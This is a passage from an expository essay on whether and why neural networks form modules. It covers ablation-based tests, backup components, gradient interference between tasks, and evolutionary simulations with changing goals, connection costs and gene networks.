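In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied both tests to larger vision and language networks. In one experiment, a network had to find the odd one out among four images, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it. With a mask for "inside", the network should do well when the odd image breaks that rule and badly when it breaks the "touching" rule. Inverting the mask should reverse the pattern. Many networks contained such modular subnetworks, although most did not divide the work perfectly. The two rules were parts of one task, so the result doesn't directly show what happens with independent tasks.

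### Units, rotations and linear maps

Masks over weights and groups of units can both miss modules that are directions in a layer's activity. Saha and colleagues look for these by applying a matrix T to the activity h and splitting the result into three blocks:

Th = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first two blocks should serve tasks A and B, and the third holds everything else. To ablate task A's block in a recurrent network, they set z_A to zero at every time step, reverse the transformation with T⁻¹ and let the network continue. They allow T three degrees of freedom:

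- At the unit level, T only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units.
- A rotation can mix units, but keeps the axes at right angles and doesn't stretch them.
- A general linear map can also stretch and skew the axes, within a limit on how unequal the stretching is.

Rotation sometimes isn't enough to separate two tasks. Suppose two hidden units hold h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and the outputs are y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = h₂. The only direction we can remove without affecting task 2 is (1, 0), and the only one we can remove without affecting task 1 is (1, 1). These are 45° apart, so no rotation can use both as axes. But the linear map z₁ = h₁ − h₂, z₂ = h₂ separates the tasks. With inputs of 3 and 1, the hidden units hold 4 and 1. Setting z₁ to zero and mapping back gives hidden values of 1 and 1, so the outputs are 0 and 1. Setting z₂ to zero instead gives hidden values of 3 and 0,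 so the outputs are 3 and 0.

Saha and colleagues summarise an ablation table with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0)

S_A is the accuracy that task A loses when its own block is removed, and C_A is the accuracy it loses when B's block is removed. S_B and C_B are the corresponding losses for task B. The index is the smaller of S_A and S_B minus the larger of C_A and C_B, so one bad entry is enough to lower it. In the invented table, the index is 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 for the clean network and 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 for the entangled one. For the feed-forward networks of Csordás and colleagues, it is 0.03 for addition and multiplication and 0.71 for the two separate sums.

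In the main experiment, each recurrent network had 256 units and was trained on 11 tasks from earlier work on multitask networks. Two of the tasks share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus activation function, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. Both kinds exceeded 95% accuracy on every task.

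| Level | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, grouped by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network has no modules for these two tasks at the level of units, and even a learned search for a better grouping of units only reached an index of 0.08. Damaging directions instead of units in the same network shows a clear double dissociation. The softplus network separates the tasks at every level, with scores close to the practical maximum of about 0.75 to 0.8. The index can't go much higher unless the damage makes answers systematically wrong, because an answer counts as correct if it falls within 36° of the target, so a network that guesses is still right a fifth of the time.

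### Could the map create the separation?

The levels are nested, since reordering is a special case of rotation (if we count reflections) and rotation is a special case of a linear map. With a perfect search, giving T more freedom could therefore only raise the score or leave it unchanged, even if the extra freedom revealed nothing important. The slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network must come from an imperfect search or from chance. Each accuracy comes from 500 trials, so its standard error is about two percentage points.

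*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that sufficiently complex nonlinear maps can align nearly any network with any algorithm, even when the network can't do the task, so the test would be worthless if it allowed them. Saha and colleagues avoid this extreme by allowing only linear maps.

They also train T only so that a simple linear readout can perform task A from z_A and task B from z_B, not to produce a double dissociation directly. They then run the whole network on held-out trials with one block removed. There is still some selection for high scores, because every 100 rounds of training they check a proxy for the index and save the best version of T. The linear scores of 0.70 and 0.47 are also the highest across all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried, so these scores are probably a little inflated.

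Overlapping tasks are a good control because the same flexible maps were used to look for modules in them. Saha and colleagues paired the task of choosing the stronger stimulus with a version that added a delay, and with another in which the network had to ignore a second set of stimuli. The best linear score for either pair was 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh. If flexible maps could make modules appear where there were none, these pairs should have scored high too.

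Two further controls used ten tanh networks trained on a different problem, in which each network received evidence about motion and colour and a cue indicated which one to report. Scores were near zero for units and rotations but averaged 0.261 for linear maps. Random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. No control map matched the real one for its network. This is strong evidence that the motion and colour subspaces were already in the networks, though having the same two controls for the multitask networks would make it more convincing.

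The motion-and-colour networks also provide a real ablation table:

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy here, so removing the motion block destroys nearly all of the network's ability to judge motion. Removing the third block lowers accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, but the index doesn't include that row. A high score therefore means that the network contains two separable parts, but it doesn't measure how much else the tasks share.

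These networks also show that a direction in activity can predict a task variable without being necessary for the task. One direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence, accounting for 77% of its variance, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Saha and colleagues also applied their three levels to pretrained networks, separating content from style in images and grammar from meaning in sentences. In the image network Swin Base, a picture's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style block as in the content block. At the unit level, the ratio was only 1.1. ResNet networks mostly failed to separate style. These tests compared which pictures or sentences lay close together and didn't measure the effects of damage, so they are weaker evidence of modules than the results from the recurrent networks.

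### Backups and the size of the damage

An ablation table can also make an important group look useless. Suppose group 1 normally does task A, and group 2 does task B but also contains a backup for task A that becomes active only when group 1 fails. Removing group 1 does almost no harm, and removing group 2 harms only task B. Task A fails only when both groups are removed, so a table of single-group ablations doesn't show that failure.

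*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured example from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Three of its components help it complete a sentence with the right name, which it scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight backups compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that it is imperfect and noisy.

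Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement made of it in the intact network. They therefore measure each component's effect twice, before and after removing the main group, and look for components whose effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other component 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablations. It requires knowing the main group first.

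Compensation can come from an opposing part that weakens, as well as from a spare part that switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied language models judging whether statements were true, and found many components that act as counterweights, constantly pushing against the main signal. If the main component contributes 10 and a counterweight contributes −4, the total is 6. Removing the main component leaves the counterweight with nothing to oppose, so both contributions disappear and the total falls by 6 instead of 10. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of the main signal, 52 were counterweights.

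Ahmad and colleagues also point out that "removing" a component can mean different things. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. Setting it to 5 removes the information about truth. Setting it to 0 moves it far below the value for false statements, to a level it may never reach in normal use, and that unusual value can itself cause some of the damage. Replacing the activation with its average is usually closer to a clean removal, but can still be wrong for a particular pair of statements.

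Csordás and colleagues saw signs of backups in networks they trained on two separate sums. When they removed one sum's hidden weights but left the input and output layers complete, the networks still reached around 90% accuracy on both sums. They suggest that the hidden layers contained several subnetworks, each able to do the task. Removing several groups at once would expose these backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten groups have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all.

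## Interference between tasks as a pressure towards separation

A network can perform well without modules, but modules might still make learning easier. Suppose two tasks share a single weight w, and their losses are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Task 1 needs a weight of 1, and task 2 needs a weight of −1. Gradient descent follows the sum of the two slopes:

2(w − 1) + 2(w + 1) = 4w

This sum is zero only at w = 0, so the weight settles there and each task keeps a loss of 1. Task 1's slope is then −2 and task 2's is +2, so either task alone would still move the weight, but together their slopes cancel. If each task has its own weight instead, the weights reach 1 and −1 and both losses fall to zero.

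### Gradient conflict

A network with many weights has a slope for each one, and the full list of slopes is the gradient. Two tasks' gradients, g₁ and g₂, conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

cos θ = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The numerator is the sum, over all weights, of the product of the two tasks' slopes. The denominator is the product of the two gradients' lengths, which keeps the cosine between −1 and 1. If the cosine is negative, a small gradient step that lowers one task's loss raises the other's. If it is zero, the step has almost no effect on the other task, and if it is positive, the step lowers both losses.

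With one shared weight w, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients is −1 whenever w is between −1 and 1. At w = 3 it is +1, because lowering the weight reduces both losses. Two tasks with different optimal weights can therefore help each other early in training and conflict later.

Spare capacity can let the network solve both tasks. Suppose task 1 also has a weight v of its own, so its loss is (w + v − 1)², while task 2's loss is still (w + 1)². Then w = −1 and v = 2 bring both losses to zero. If both weights start at zero, task 1's gradient is (−2, −2) and task 2's is (2, 0), with a cosine of −0.71 between them. The slopes for w cancel, so the first step changes only v, and task 2's loss stays the same. With a step size of 0.1, the total loss takes 29 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value, compared with 11 steps if each task has one weight to itself. Both versions have two weights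 and end up with no error, so interference here only slows training.

The cosine stays at −0.71 throughout those 29 steps. The conflict fades because the gradients shrink towards zero as both losses do, and the cosine doesn't depend on the gradients' size. In a large network, the cosine may also be closer to zero from the start. Two random directions in a space of n weights typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 weights. This is only a baseline, because real gradients aren't random, especially when the tasks share inputs.

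### Naming an object and locating it

Primate brains identify objects and locate them along separate pathways. In *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?* (1989), Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn used small networks to test whether this division makes the computation easier. Each image was a 5 × 5 grid containing one of nine shapes in one of nine positions. Nine output units indicated the shape and another nine its position. Both tasks use the same inputs, but neither depends on the other's answer.

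In some networks, every hidden unit connected to all 18 outputs, while in others one group of hidden units connected only to the shape outputs and the rest only to the position outputs. Splitting the units improved performance "only under some circumstances", and the split networks developed more efficient internal representations if both groups had enough resources. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990) put the result more strongly in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, saying that a network with its hidden units split in the right proportion learned much more efficiently than an undivided one. The proportion matters because the tasks aren't equally hard. A network can learn the positions without any hidden units, so most of the units should go to the shapes.

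Rueckl and colleagues chose the splits themselves. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and Barto published a system in which several expert networks could learn to divide the same two tasks among themselves. Jacobs and Jordan describe a later version in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, with three experts that had 36, 18 and no hidden units. The experts received the image and a signal specifying the task. A separate gating network received only the signal and gave each expert a share g of the final output, with the shares summing to 1.

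Training then calculates how much responsibility each expert has for an example:

rᵢ = gᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is expert i's squared error and σ sets how sharply the experts compete (the full version allows a different σ for each). If two experts have equal shares and squared errors of 1 and 3, and σ is 1, their responsibilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Training multiplies each expert's correction by its responsibility and moves the gating shares towards the responsibilities. An expert that starts with a slightly lower error on a task therefore learns more from it and gets a larger share of it next time. In the simulations, an expert with hidden units always came to handle the shapes, and the expert without any came to handle the positions.

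The allocation was sensible, but the designers had already divided the network into experts and made them compete. Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, points out that such a system is difficult to build without a bias towards modules. The allocation is therefore weak evidence that interference alone would divide an ordinary network.

### Letting evolution choose the split

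In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, Bullinaria (2001) returned to the original images and used simulated evolution to set how many of the 18 hidden units served shape, position or both. Each of the 200 networks in the population started with random weights and learned by gradient descent. Networks that learned well were more likely to survive and reproduce. Offspring inherited the layout and the learning settings, such as step sizes, but not the learned weights.

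When the networks learned by reducing squared error, the shared hidden units almost disappeared, even though the population began with a non-modular layout. This fit the idea that interference produces modules, but networks that learned with cross-entropy, another common loss, evolved the opposite layout, in which the hidden units served both tasks. Those networks also learned better than the modular ones. Changing the formula for fitness had little effect, so the difference came from the loss used in learning.

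Eighteen hidden units are close to the minimum for these tasks, so Bullinaria repeated the simulations with 36. Cross-entropy again produced shared units. With squared error, modules evolved in some runs but not in others, and even a different random seed could change the result.

### Why the loss matters so much

The output units in these networks use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is o(1 − o), where o is the output, so it is nearly flat at both ends. For a correct answer t of 0 or 1, the correction to a weight leading into an output unit is proportional to one of these:

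- squared error: (t − o) × o(1 − o)
- cross-entropy: t − o

Suppose the output is 0.01 and should be 1. The correction is 0.0098 with squared error and 0.99 with cross-entropy, about 100 times as large. With squared error, an output of 0.5 gets a correction of 0.125, which is larger than the correction for 0.01 even though 0.5 is closer to 1.

If learning one task pushes the other task's output to the wrong end of its range, training with squared error corrects that output slowly. Using separate hidden units for each task avoids much of this interference. Training with cross-entropy corrects the output quickly, so the networks gain more from using every hidden unit for both tasks than they lose through interference.

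Bullinaria later compared four learning rules in networks with 32 hidden units. A network's fitness now depended on how few passes through the 81 images it needed to classify them all correctly.

| Learning rule | Hidden units that evolved | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Separate | Slowest |
| Squared error, with targets of 0.1 and 0.9 | Separate | Third |
| Squared error, with 0.1 added to the sigmoid's slope | Shared | Second |
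| Cross-entropy | Shared | Fastest |

The third rule is the most informative because it changes only the suspected cause. Adding 0.1 to the slope raises the correction for the output of 0.01 from 0.0098 to about 0.11, which removed the advantage of modules. Rueckl and colleagues used the second rule, so the benefit they found from splitting may be largely due to that rule's slow recovery from interference.

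Forcing the networks into the opposite layout slowed learning under all four rules. But cross-entropy networks with a modular layout still learned faster than networks using any of the other rules, so the rule mattered more than the layout. When Bullinaria let evolution blend squared error and cross-entropy in any proportion, the networks evolved almost pure cross-entropy and shared hidden units. The units remained shared at every network size tested, from 9 hidden units to 1,000.

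Even with an efficient learning rule, modules remain advantageous for some pairs of tasks. Bullinaria also trained networks to classify points described by two numbers in two different ways, just as animals can be classified by whether they are edible and by whether they are dangerous. With 200 hidden units and no limit on connections, one pair of tasks led to shared units and another to separate ones. The outcome depended on how the two classifications overlapped, the difficulty of each, the number of classes and the complexity of the boundaries between them, and Bullinaria found no simple rule for predicting it. When the networks could have fewer than half of the possible connections, modules evolved for every pair tested, but the limit on connections is then a second pressure towards separation, in addition to interference.

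### An advantage that evolution may not reach

Bullinaria's networks inherited a layout and learned their weights. Evolving both is harder. Calabretta and Parisi (2001), in *Evolving modular architectures for neural networks*, report that evolving them together worked poorly on the shape and position tasks, for three reasons. A change in layout can suddenly make well-adapted weights harmful. Evolution also failed to give each task a suitable number of hidden units. And a good mutation in one module can arrive together with a bad mutation in the other. This last problem is a kind of interference that separate wiring doesn't prevent, because selection acts on the whole network.

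Most of these networks were small, and interference might matter more in large ones, where each unit receives more irrelevant inputs. *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size* (Tosh and McNally, 2015) compared two layouts, each with either 16 or 96 inputs. The modular layout divided the inputs into groups of eight, each with its own four hidden units, and all the hidden units fed a single output. The fully connected layout linked every input to every hidden unit. Both had to accept 100 of 256 random patterns and reject the rest. Simulated evolution adjusted only their weights.

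The researchers repeated the comparison with an easier task, a stricter threshold for accepting a pattern, and less sensitive units. By the end of training, the modular networks compared with the fully connected ones as follows:

| Version | Modular layout, 16 inputs | Modular layout, 96 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Worse | No clear difference |
| Easier task | No clear difference | Better |
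| Stricter threshold | Worse | No clear difference |
| Less sensitive units | Worse | Worse, by a larger margin |

In the original version, the large modular network was also ahead early in training. Increasing network size therefore helped modules relative to full connectivity in three of the four versions, but they had a lasting lead only on the easier task. In those three versions, large modular networks also did slightly better than networks with the same number of randomly placed connections.

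These results have limited relevance to independent tasks, because the networks made one decision from several streams of input and there was no second task to cause interference. Tosh and McNally could not tell whether the fully connected networks did worse because of the more complicated inputs or the number of connections. The training method may also have contributed, since it changed every weight at random in every generation, and each hidden unit had 96 incoming weights in the large fully connected network, compared with eight in the modular one.

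In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh (2016) let evolution switch the connections between inputs and hidden units on and off. None of the 20 runs that started from a fully connected network with 96 inputs produced a clearly modular design. The evolved networks also performed worse than networks of the same size with fixed layouts. Modules also failed to appear in larger networks, with a different task, with faster or slower mutation, and when the networks started with no connections. Tosh concludes that gradual evolution gets stuck in non-modular designs from which it can't reach the better modular ones.

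Random switching may explain part of this failure. The evolved networks kept an average of 2,306 of their 4,608 possible connections. Each connection had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching on or off in each generation, which by itself would leave half of them, or 2,304, on after 10,000 generations. Selection therefore seems to have had little influence on the number of connections. A perfectly modular network of this size uses only 384 connections, and switching would add about four links between modules to every copy of it in every generation. But switching can't be the whole explanation, because modules also failed to evolve when Tosh made the loss of a connection permanent.

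Modules can also form by copying existing parts. Tosh trained a single module with eight inputs, then repeatedly duplicated the whole network, including its weights, to make 2, 4, 8 and 16 modules. Each duplication lowered fitness at first, but the larger network usually recovered and ended up fitter than before. Recovery took longer as the networks grew. The copied weights were useful in their new positions, which could help a newly enlarged network survive until it improves.

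This result shows that growth by duplication can raise fitness, but not that the benefit comes from keeping modules apart. Each new module also brought a new stream of inputs, and Tosh suggests that the extra information may explain the higher fitness. The simulation allowed no connections between one module's inputs and another's hidden units, so evolution could not have mixed the modules.

### When both tasks already work

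Interference can favour separate units while a network is still learning, but not once the network does every task perfectly. In the small network whose hidden units hold the sum and the difference of its inputs, both losses are zero, so both gradients are zero and further training leaves the mixture unchanged. Interference could favour the separate solution only by making the mixed one harder to reach.

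Even when some layouts learn faster than others, something has to select the faster ones. Bullinaria's simulated evolution could do so because it compared the learning speeds of many networks with different layouts. Gradient descent on a single network makes no such comparison, and Bullinaria notes that it usually leaves the hidden layer shared among the tasks.

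## Evolution: changing goals, connection costs and added functions

In simulated evolution, selection for performance on one fixed goal rarely produces modules, as Tosh's runs showed. Modules evolve more readily when the goal keeps changing, when connections carry a fitness penalty, when a network has to gain a new function without losing an old one, or when there is noise.

### An evolutionary run

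In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson used a simple artificial retina with eight black-or-white pixels, four on the left and four on the right, which allow 256 possible images. Some patterns on each side count as objects, and the network must report whether both sides contain one.

A run begins with 1,000 randomly connected networks. Each has up to three hidden layers, and every weight is −2, −1, 1 or 2. The program shows each network all 256 images and records the share it gets right. To choose a parent, the program draws two networks at random and takes the better one. It copies the parent and mutates the copy, which has a 20% chance of gaining a connection and a 20% chance of losing one. On average, about two of the copy's weights also move one step up or down, and each unit's bias has a 1 in 24 chance of doing the same. The program ranks the networks to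 decide which survive, and repeats the cycle for 25,000 generations.

The researchers estimated that about 10⁹⁰ networks are possible. A run can visit only a tiny fraction of them, so the result depends heavily on which networks small mutations can reach.

The retina task is a single task with one answer, but its two parts, looking for an object on the left and looking for one on the right, are independent. A modular solution has one group of units for each side and a small final part that combines their outputs.

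### Goals that keep changing

In 2005 Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve when the goal changes but the sub-problems stay the same. They evolved logic circuits and small neural networks. *Evolution of Modularity*, a post on an AI safety research forum, describes the circuit experiments. A fixed goal produced highly non-modular circuits. Modular circuits evolved when the researchers switched the goal every 20 generations, each time combining the same sub-problems differently. In the retina task, the equivalent is to alternate the goal between "an object on both sides" and "an object on either side".

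A simple example shows why modules help with such a switch. Suppose one hidden unit outputs 1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if there isn't, and another does the same for the right. The output unit adds these two values to its own bias and outputs yes if the total is zero or more.

| Objects present | Total with a bias of −1 | Total with a bias of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 1 (yes) | 2 (yes) |
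| One side | −1 (no) | 0 (yes) |
| Neither side | −3 (no) | −2 (no) |

Raising one bias by one step turns "both" into "either", and the units that recognise objects don't have to change. In an entangled network, the same switch might require many changes at once. Modules therefore help a lineage whose goal switches repeatedly, even though they don't raise a network's score on the current goal.

This advantage lasts only while the goal keeps changing. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, notes that modularity drops abruptly once the changes stop. This is probably due to the drift towards non-modular designs that Kashtan and colleagues describe, since such designs usually score better on a fixed goal. To promote modules, the changes must also preserve the sub-problems. According to Espinosa-Soto, switching between random goals does not promote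 modules.

On the retina task, Clune and colleagues found that switching goals had little effect when the switches came too slowly, presumably because modules had time to decay between switches. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) adds that the effect doesn't always appear in other types of network, and that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this modular way. In nature, bacteria from changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones, but Espinosa-Soto reports that fly and mammal species don't follow the same pattern.

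In 2022 a small group of AI safety researchers tried to repeat the neural-network version of the 2005 experiment and got non-modular networks with both fixed and changing goals. Varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method didn't make them modular. The group had not copied the original selection method exactly, and had not tried the logic circuits. One of its explanations was that alternating between the same two goals might favour an entangled network that is good at that particular switch. Another was that its program couldn't find the modular solutions.

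The second explanation seems more likely to me, because Clune and colleagues did get modules when they switched between the same two goals on the same task, using mutations very close to the original ones. Even so, an effect that depends on such details is less general than the 2005 result suggested.

The group proposed a test in which a network could not succeed by specialising in one switch between goals. The network would see two handwritten digits, x and y, and have to output ax + by, with the values of a and b changing during training. It would always need to recognise the digits, but no particular combination would last. Someone then tried a small version with gradient descent, changing a and b every ten passes through the data. To test for modularity, they replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activity changed, relative to the activity's overall size. The change averaged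 0.55 with varying goals, about a fifth lower than the 0.68 with a fixed goal of x + y. However, these averages come from roughly four runs of each kind, and training with varying goals sometimes failed completely. The measure is also indirect, since activity that never responds to either digit would lower it too.

### A cost on connections

Biological connections take material to build and energy to run, so evolution might remove unnecessary ones. Clune and colleagues tested whether this pressure alone could produce modules when the goal stayed the same. Selection was based only on performance in half of their runs, and on both performance and a connection cost in the other half. This cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections, calculated after the program had positioned the hidden units to minimize it.

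Performance still mattered more than connection cost, because the program ignored cost in 75% of its comparisons between networks. In the other 25%, a network won only if it was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The table gives medians or percentages from 50 runs of each kind, except for the last two rows, which come from a follow-up experiment.

| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
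|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Images answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect unit for each side | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Surprisingly, adding selection for low connection cost improved performance on the task. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer connections have fewer weights to get right, and that a mutation in one part of a modular network does less damage to the rest. When selection ignored connection cost, many populations also stayed among high-cost, non-modular designs that did not include the best solutions.

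The rows on inputs and perfect units are better evidence of modules than Q, which tends to be higher in sparse networks even when their connections are random. In Espinosa-Soto's random networks of ten units, the highest Q of any division averaged 0.278 with 20 connections and 0.135 with 50. A connection cost could therefore raise Q by removing connections, without separating any tasks. Something like this probably happened when Clune and colleagues replaced the retina task with one that has no separable halves, reporting whether any four of the eight pixels were black. The cost still raised Q, though not as far as on the original task.

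By contrast, it's hard to see how sparseness alone would put all the left inputs in one group and all the right inputs in another. But 44% of the runs with a connection cost did not divide the inputs this way, so the cost makes the expected modules more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

The retina's layout could have given the connection cost an unfair advantage, because the left pixels sit next to one another and a cost on length favours connections between neighbours. When the researchers shuffled the input positions to check this, Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the original result, and the median network still answered every image correctly. Counting connections instead of measuring their length also worked. Using a random number as each network's second score didn't work, so the benefit didn't come merely from having two scores.

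Making mutations remove connections more often also failed to make the networks modular. Even when removals were ten times as likely as additions, the networks kept about as many connections as before. Apparently, they had come to rely on connections they could have done without, so selection for performance preserved them.

Clune and colleagues tested adaptation to a new goal by collecting 50 networks of each kind that solved the original goal perfectly. Starting from "both", this took 110 runs with the cost and 320 without it. They then made 1,000 copies of each network and switched the goal. The median of 3 generations is plausible for a network like the one in the arithmetic above, which needs only one bias to rise by one step. Each copy has a 1 in 48 chance of getting that mutation, so about 21 of the 1,000 would get it in one round, although most would also carry other mutations. The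 comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of modules, because the cost still applied after the switch and the networks evolved under it had fewer connections to adjust.

Networks evolved with a connection cost and a fixed goal were about as modular as the best networks evolved with changing goals alone. Combining the cost with changing goals raised Q further.

The most relevant test for independent tasks used five outputs. Each output indicated whether exactly one of its own two inputs was on, so the five tasks shared only the hidden layer. With a connection cost, nearly every run evolved a separate module for each task. Runs selected for performance alone almost never did, even though no task needed another's inputs.

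### Adding a function while keeping the old one

A network may have to gain a new function while keeping its existing ones. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, studied this in simulated gene networks, where the units are genes that switch one another on or off. Each network starts with some genes on and others off, and the genes update repeatedly until they settle into a stable pattern. Different starting states can lead to different patterns, much as cells with the same genes become skin in one place and muscle in another.

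Each network had ten genes. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that could produce one pattern, I. For the next 1,500 generations, it favoured networks that could produce both pattern I and a new pattern, II. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states.

Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. Genes that stayed the same tended to form one module, and genes that switched tended to form another. In one example, modularity (Q) rose from 0.18 to 0.39.

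The cause was pleiotropy, which means that one gene affects several traits. Suppose gene A must be on in both patterns, while gene B must be on in pattern I and off in pattern II. Write 1 for on and −1 for off, and let a gene be on when its total input is positive. A receives an input of 1 from other genes that stay on, plus w times the state of B:

- pattern I: 1 + w
- pattern II: 1 − w

If w is 2, the totals are 3 and −1, so A wrongly switches off in pattern II. If w is −2, it switches off in pattern I instead. Only a weak link, or none, leaves A correct in both patterns. A link from A to B can stop B from switching, because A's signal is constant. Every strong link between the two sets of genes therefore makes one of the patterns harder to produce, and selection removes such links.

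This also explains why modularity did not rise when *every* gene had opposite states in the two patterns. If A and B are both on in pattern I and both off in pattern II, a link from B to A with a weight of 2 gives A an input of 2 in pattern I and −2 in pattern II, which is correct both times. The populations learned both patterns without any pressure to separate the genes. Having two functions therefore favors modularity only if some parts must stay the same while others change.

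A module here is a group of genes that change together. Both modules contribute to both patterns, so removing either one would spoil pattern I and pattern II, and neither pattern has a module of its own. Gene circuits can also use the same parts for two functions. The result applies to independent tasks only by analogy. It shows how keeping one output steady while another changes can remove links between them.

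Unlike the modularity produced by changing goals, this modularity stayed at about the same level for at least 10,000 further generations, because selection required both patterns in every generation. Adding a third pattern that divided the genes into smaller groups raised modularity again.

The modules also made some later changes easier. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner evolved networks with two modules and then selected for a fourth pattern. Fitness rose much faster when the new pattern combined existing states of the two modules than when it was random. A random pattern usually also requires new states within the modules, so the comparison shows that networks can easily reuse existing module states, but it doesn't show that modules make every new function easier to evolve.

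### Is sparseness enough?

Both routes produce networks with few links between groups, so sparseness may be the real cause of their modularity. Espinosa-Soto tested this with a score that corrects for Q's tendency to be higher in sparse networks. The score is the number of standard deviations by which a network's Q exceeds the average Q of random networks with the same number of connections on each gene.

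Espinosa-Soto first applied this to 12 published gene networks that control development in plants and animals. All 12 scored above zero. If real networks were only as modular as their sparseness implied, the chance of all 12 doing so would be about 1 in 4,000. The scores ranged from 0.4 for a network in immune cells to 11.3 for one in sea urchins.

The next experiment evolved networks of ten genes while varying how readily mutations added connections. Selection again favoured one pattern and then two. This time the score was based on a specific division of the genes, with the five that stay the same in one group and the five that switch in the other.

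| Expected connections (of 100 possible) | Score after one pattern | Score after two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.14 | 2.57 |
| 70 | 0.07 | 1.29 |

Sparseness was neither necessary nor sufficient for modules to evolve, but it amplified an existing pressure towards them. Modules evolved even when 70% of all possible connections existed. When selection favoured two patterns, halving the expected number of connections from 40 to 20 raised the modularity score from 2.17 to 2.89. When selection favoured only one pattern, the same change left networks slightly less modular than chance, with the score falling from −0.44 to −0.63.

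Selection made the networks modular by moving connections into the modules rather than removing them. Networks with 30 expected connections still had 30.1 on average after evolving both patterns. Random disturbances to the starting states strengthened the effect, also without requiring sparser networks. Raising the chance of flipping each gene's starting state from 1% to 5% increased the modularity score from 2.01 to 2.64.

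These results are compatible with the retina experiment. Mutation set the number of connections in Espinosa-Soto's networks, whereas the retina networks were under selection against each unnecessary connection. The retina task also has two separable halves, so a connection cost could have strengthened an existing advantage of keeping them apart. But without the cost, that advantage was too weak to produce a left-right division in any of the 50 runs, so in that setting the cost determined whether modules appeared.

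### When change joins the modules

Environmental change can also work against modules. Hintze and Adami (2008), in *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks*, evolved artificial cells with a simple chemistry of 608 molecules. The surroundings supplied the 53 smallest, called precursors, and a cell gained fitness by turning them into the other 555. Cells began with five genes and evolved large metabolic networks, one of which had 534 genes and made or used 435 molecules.

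In the stable environment, the sources of the precursors never moved. In the changing one, they moved constantly, and a random quarter of the precursors were missing at any time. Modularity rose over the long run in both, which fits the idea that added functions produce modules, since cells had to make more and more kinds of molecule. But for most of the time, networks in the changing environment were less modular, on average over nine runs. (Hintze and Adami used a score based on how information spreads through a network, rather than Q.)

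The cells in the changing environment had evolved ways to make precursors from other molecules when the usual supply failed. Several genes could produce the same precursor from different starting materials. These extra routes connected pathways that could otherwise have stayed separate. The connections were useful, as networks from the changing environment largely kept their ability to survive missing precursors as they evolved, while networks from the stable environment lost some of theirs.

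This doesn't contradict Kashtan and Alon, because the changes here were random, whereas theirs were new combinations of familiar sub-problems. Alternative pathways that cross module boundaries help a network when inputs disappear unpredictably, while keeping the earlier steps unchanged helps when the final step keeps changing.

Some backups lie within a single module, however. Hintze and Adami also looked for pairs of genes where a cell could lose either gene but not both, which usually means that each can replace the other. They found 44 such pairs in one network, and the two genes in a pair tended to lie close together within a module. In other pairs, making more of one gene's product could partly make up for a shortage of the other's. The genes in those pairs were more often in different modules, so a cell could repair damage in one module by drawing on another.

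### Learning a second skill

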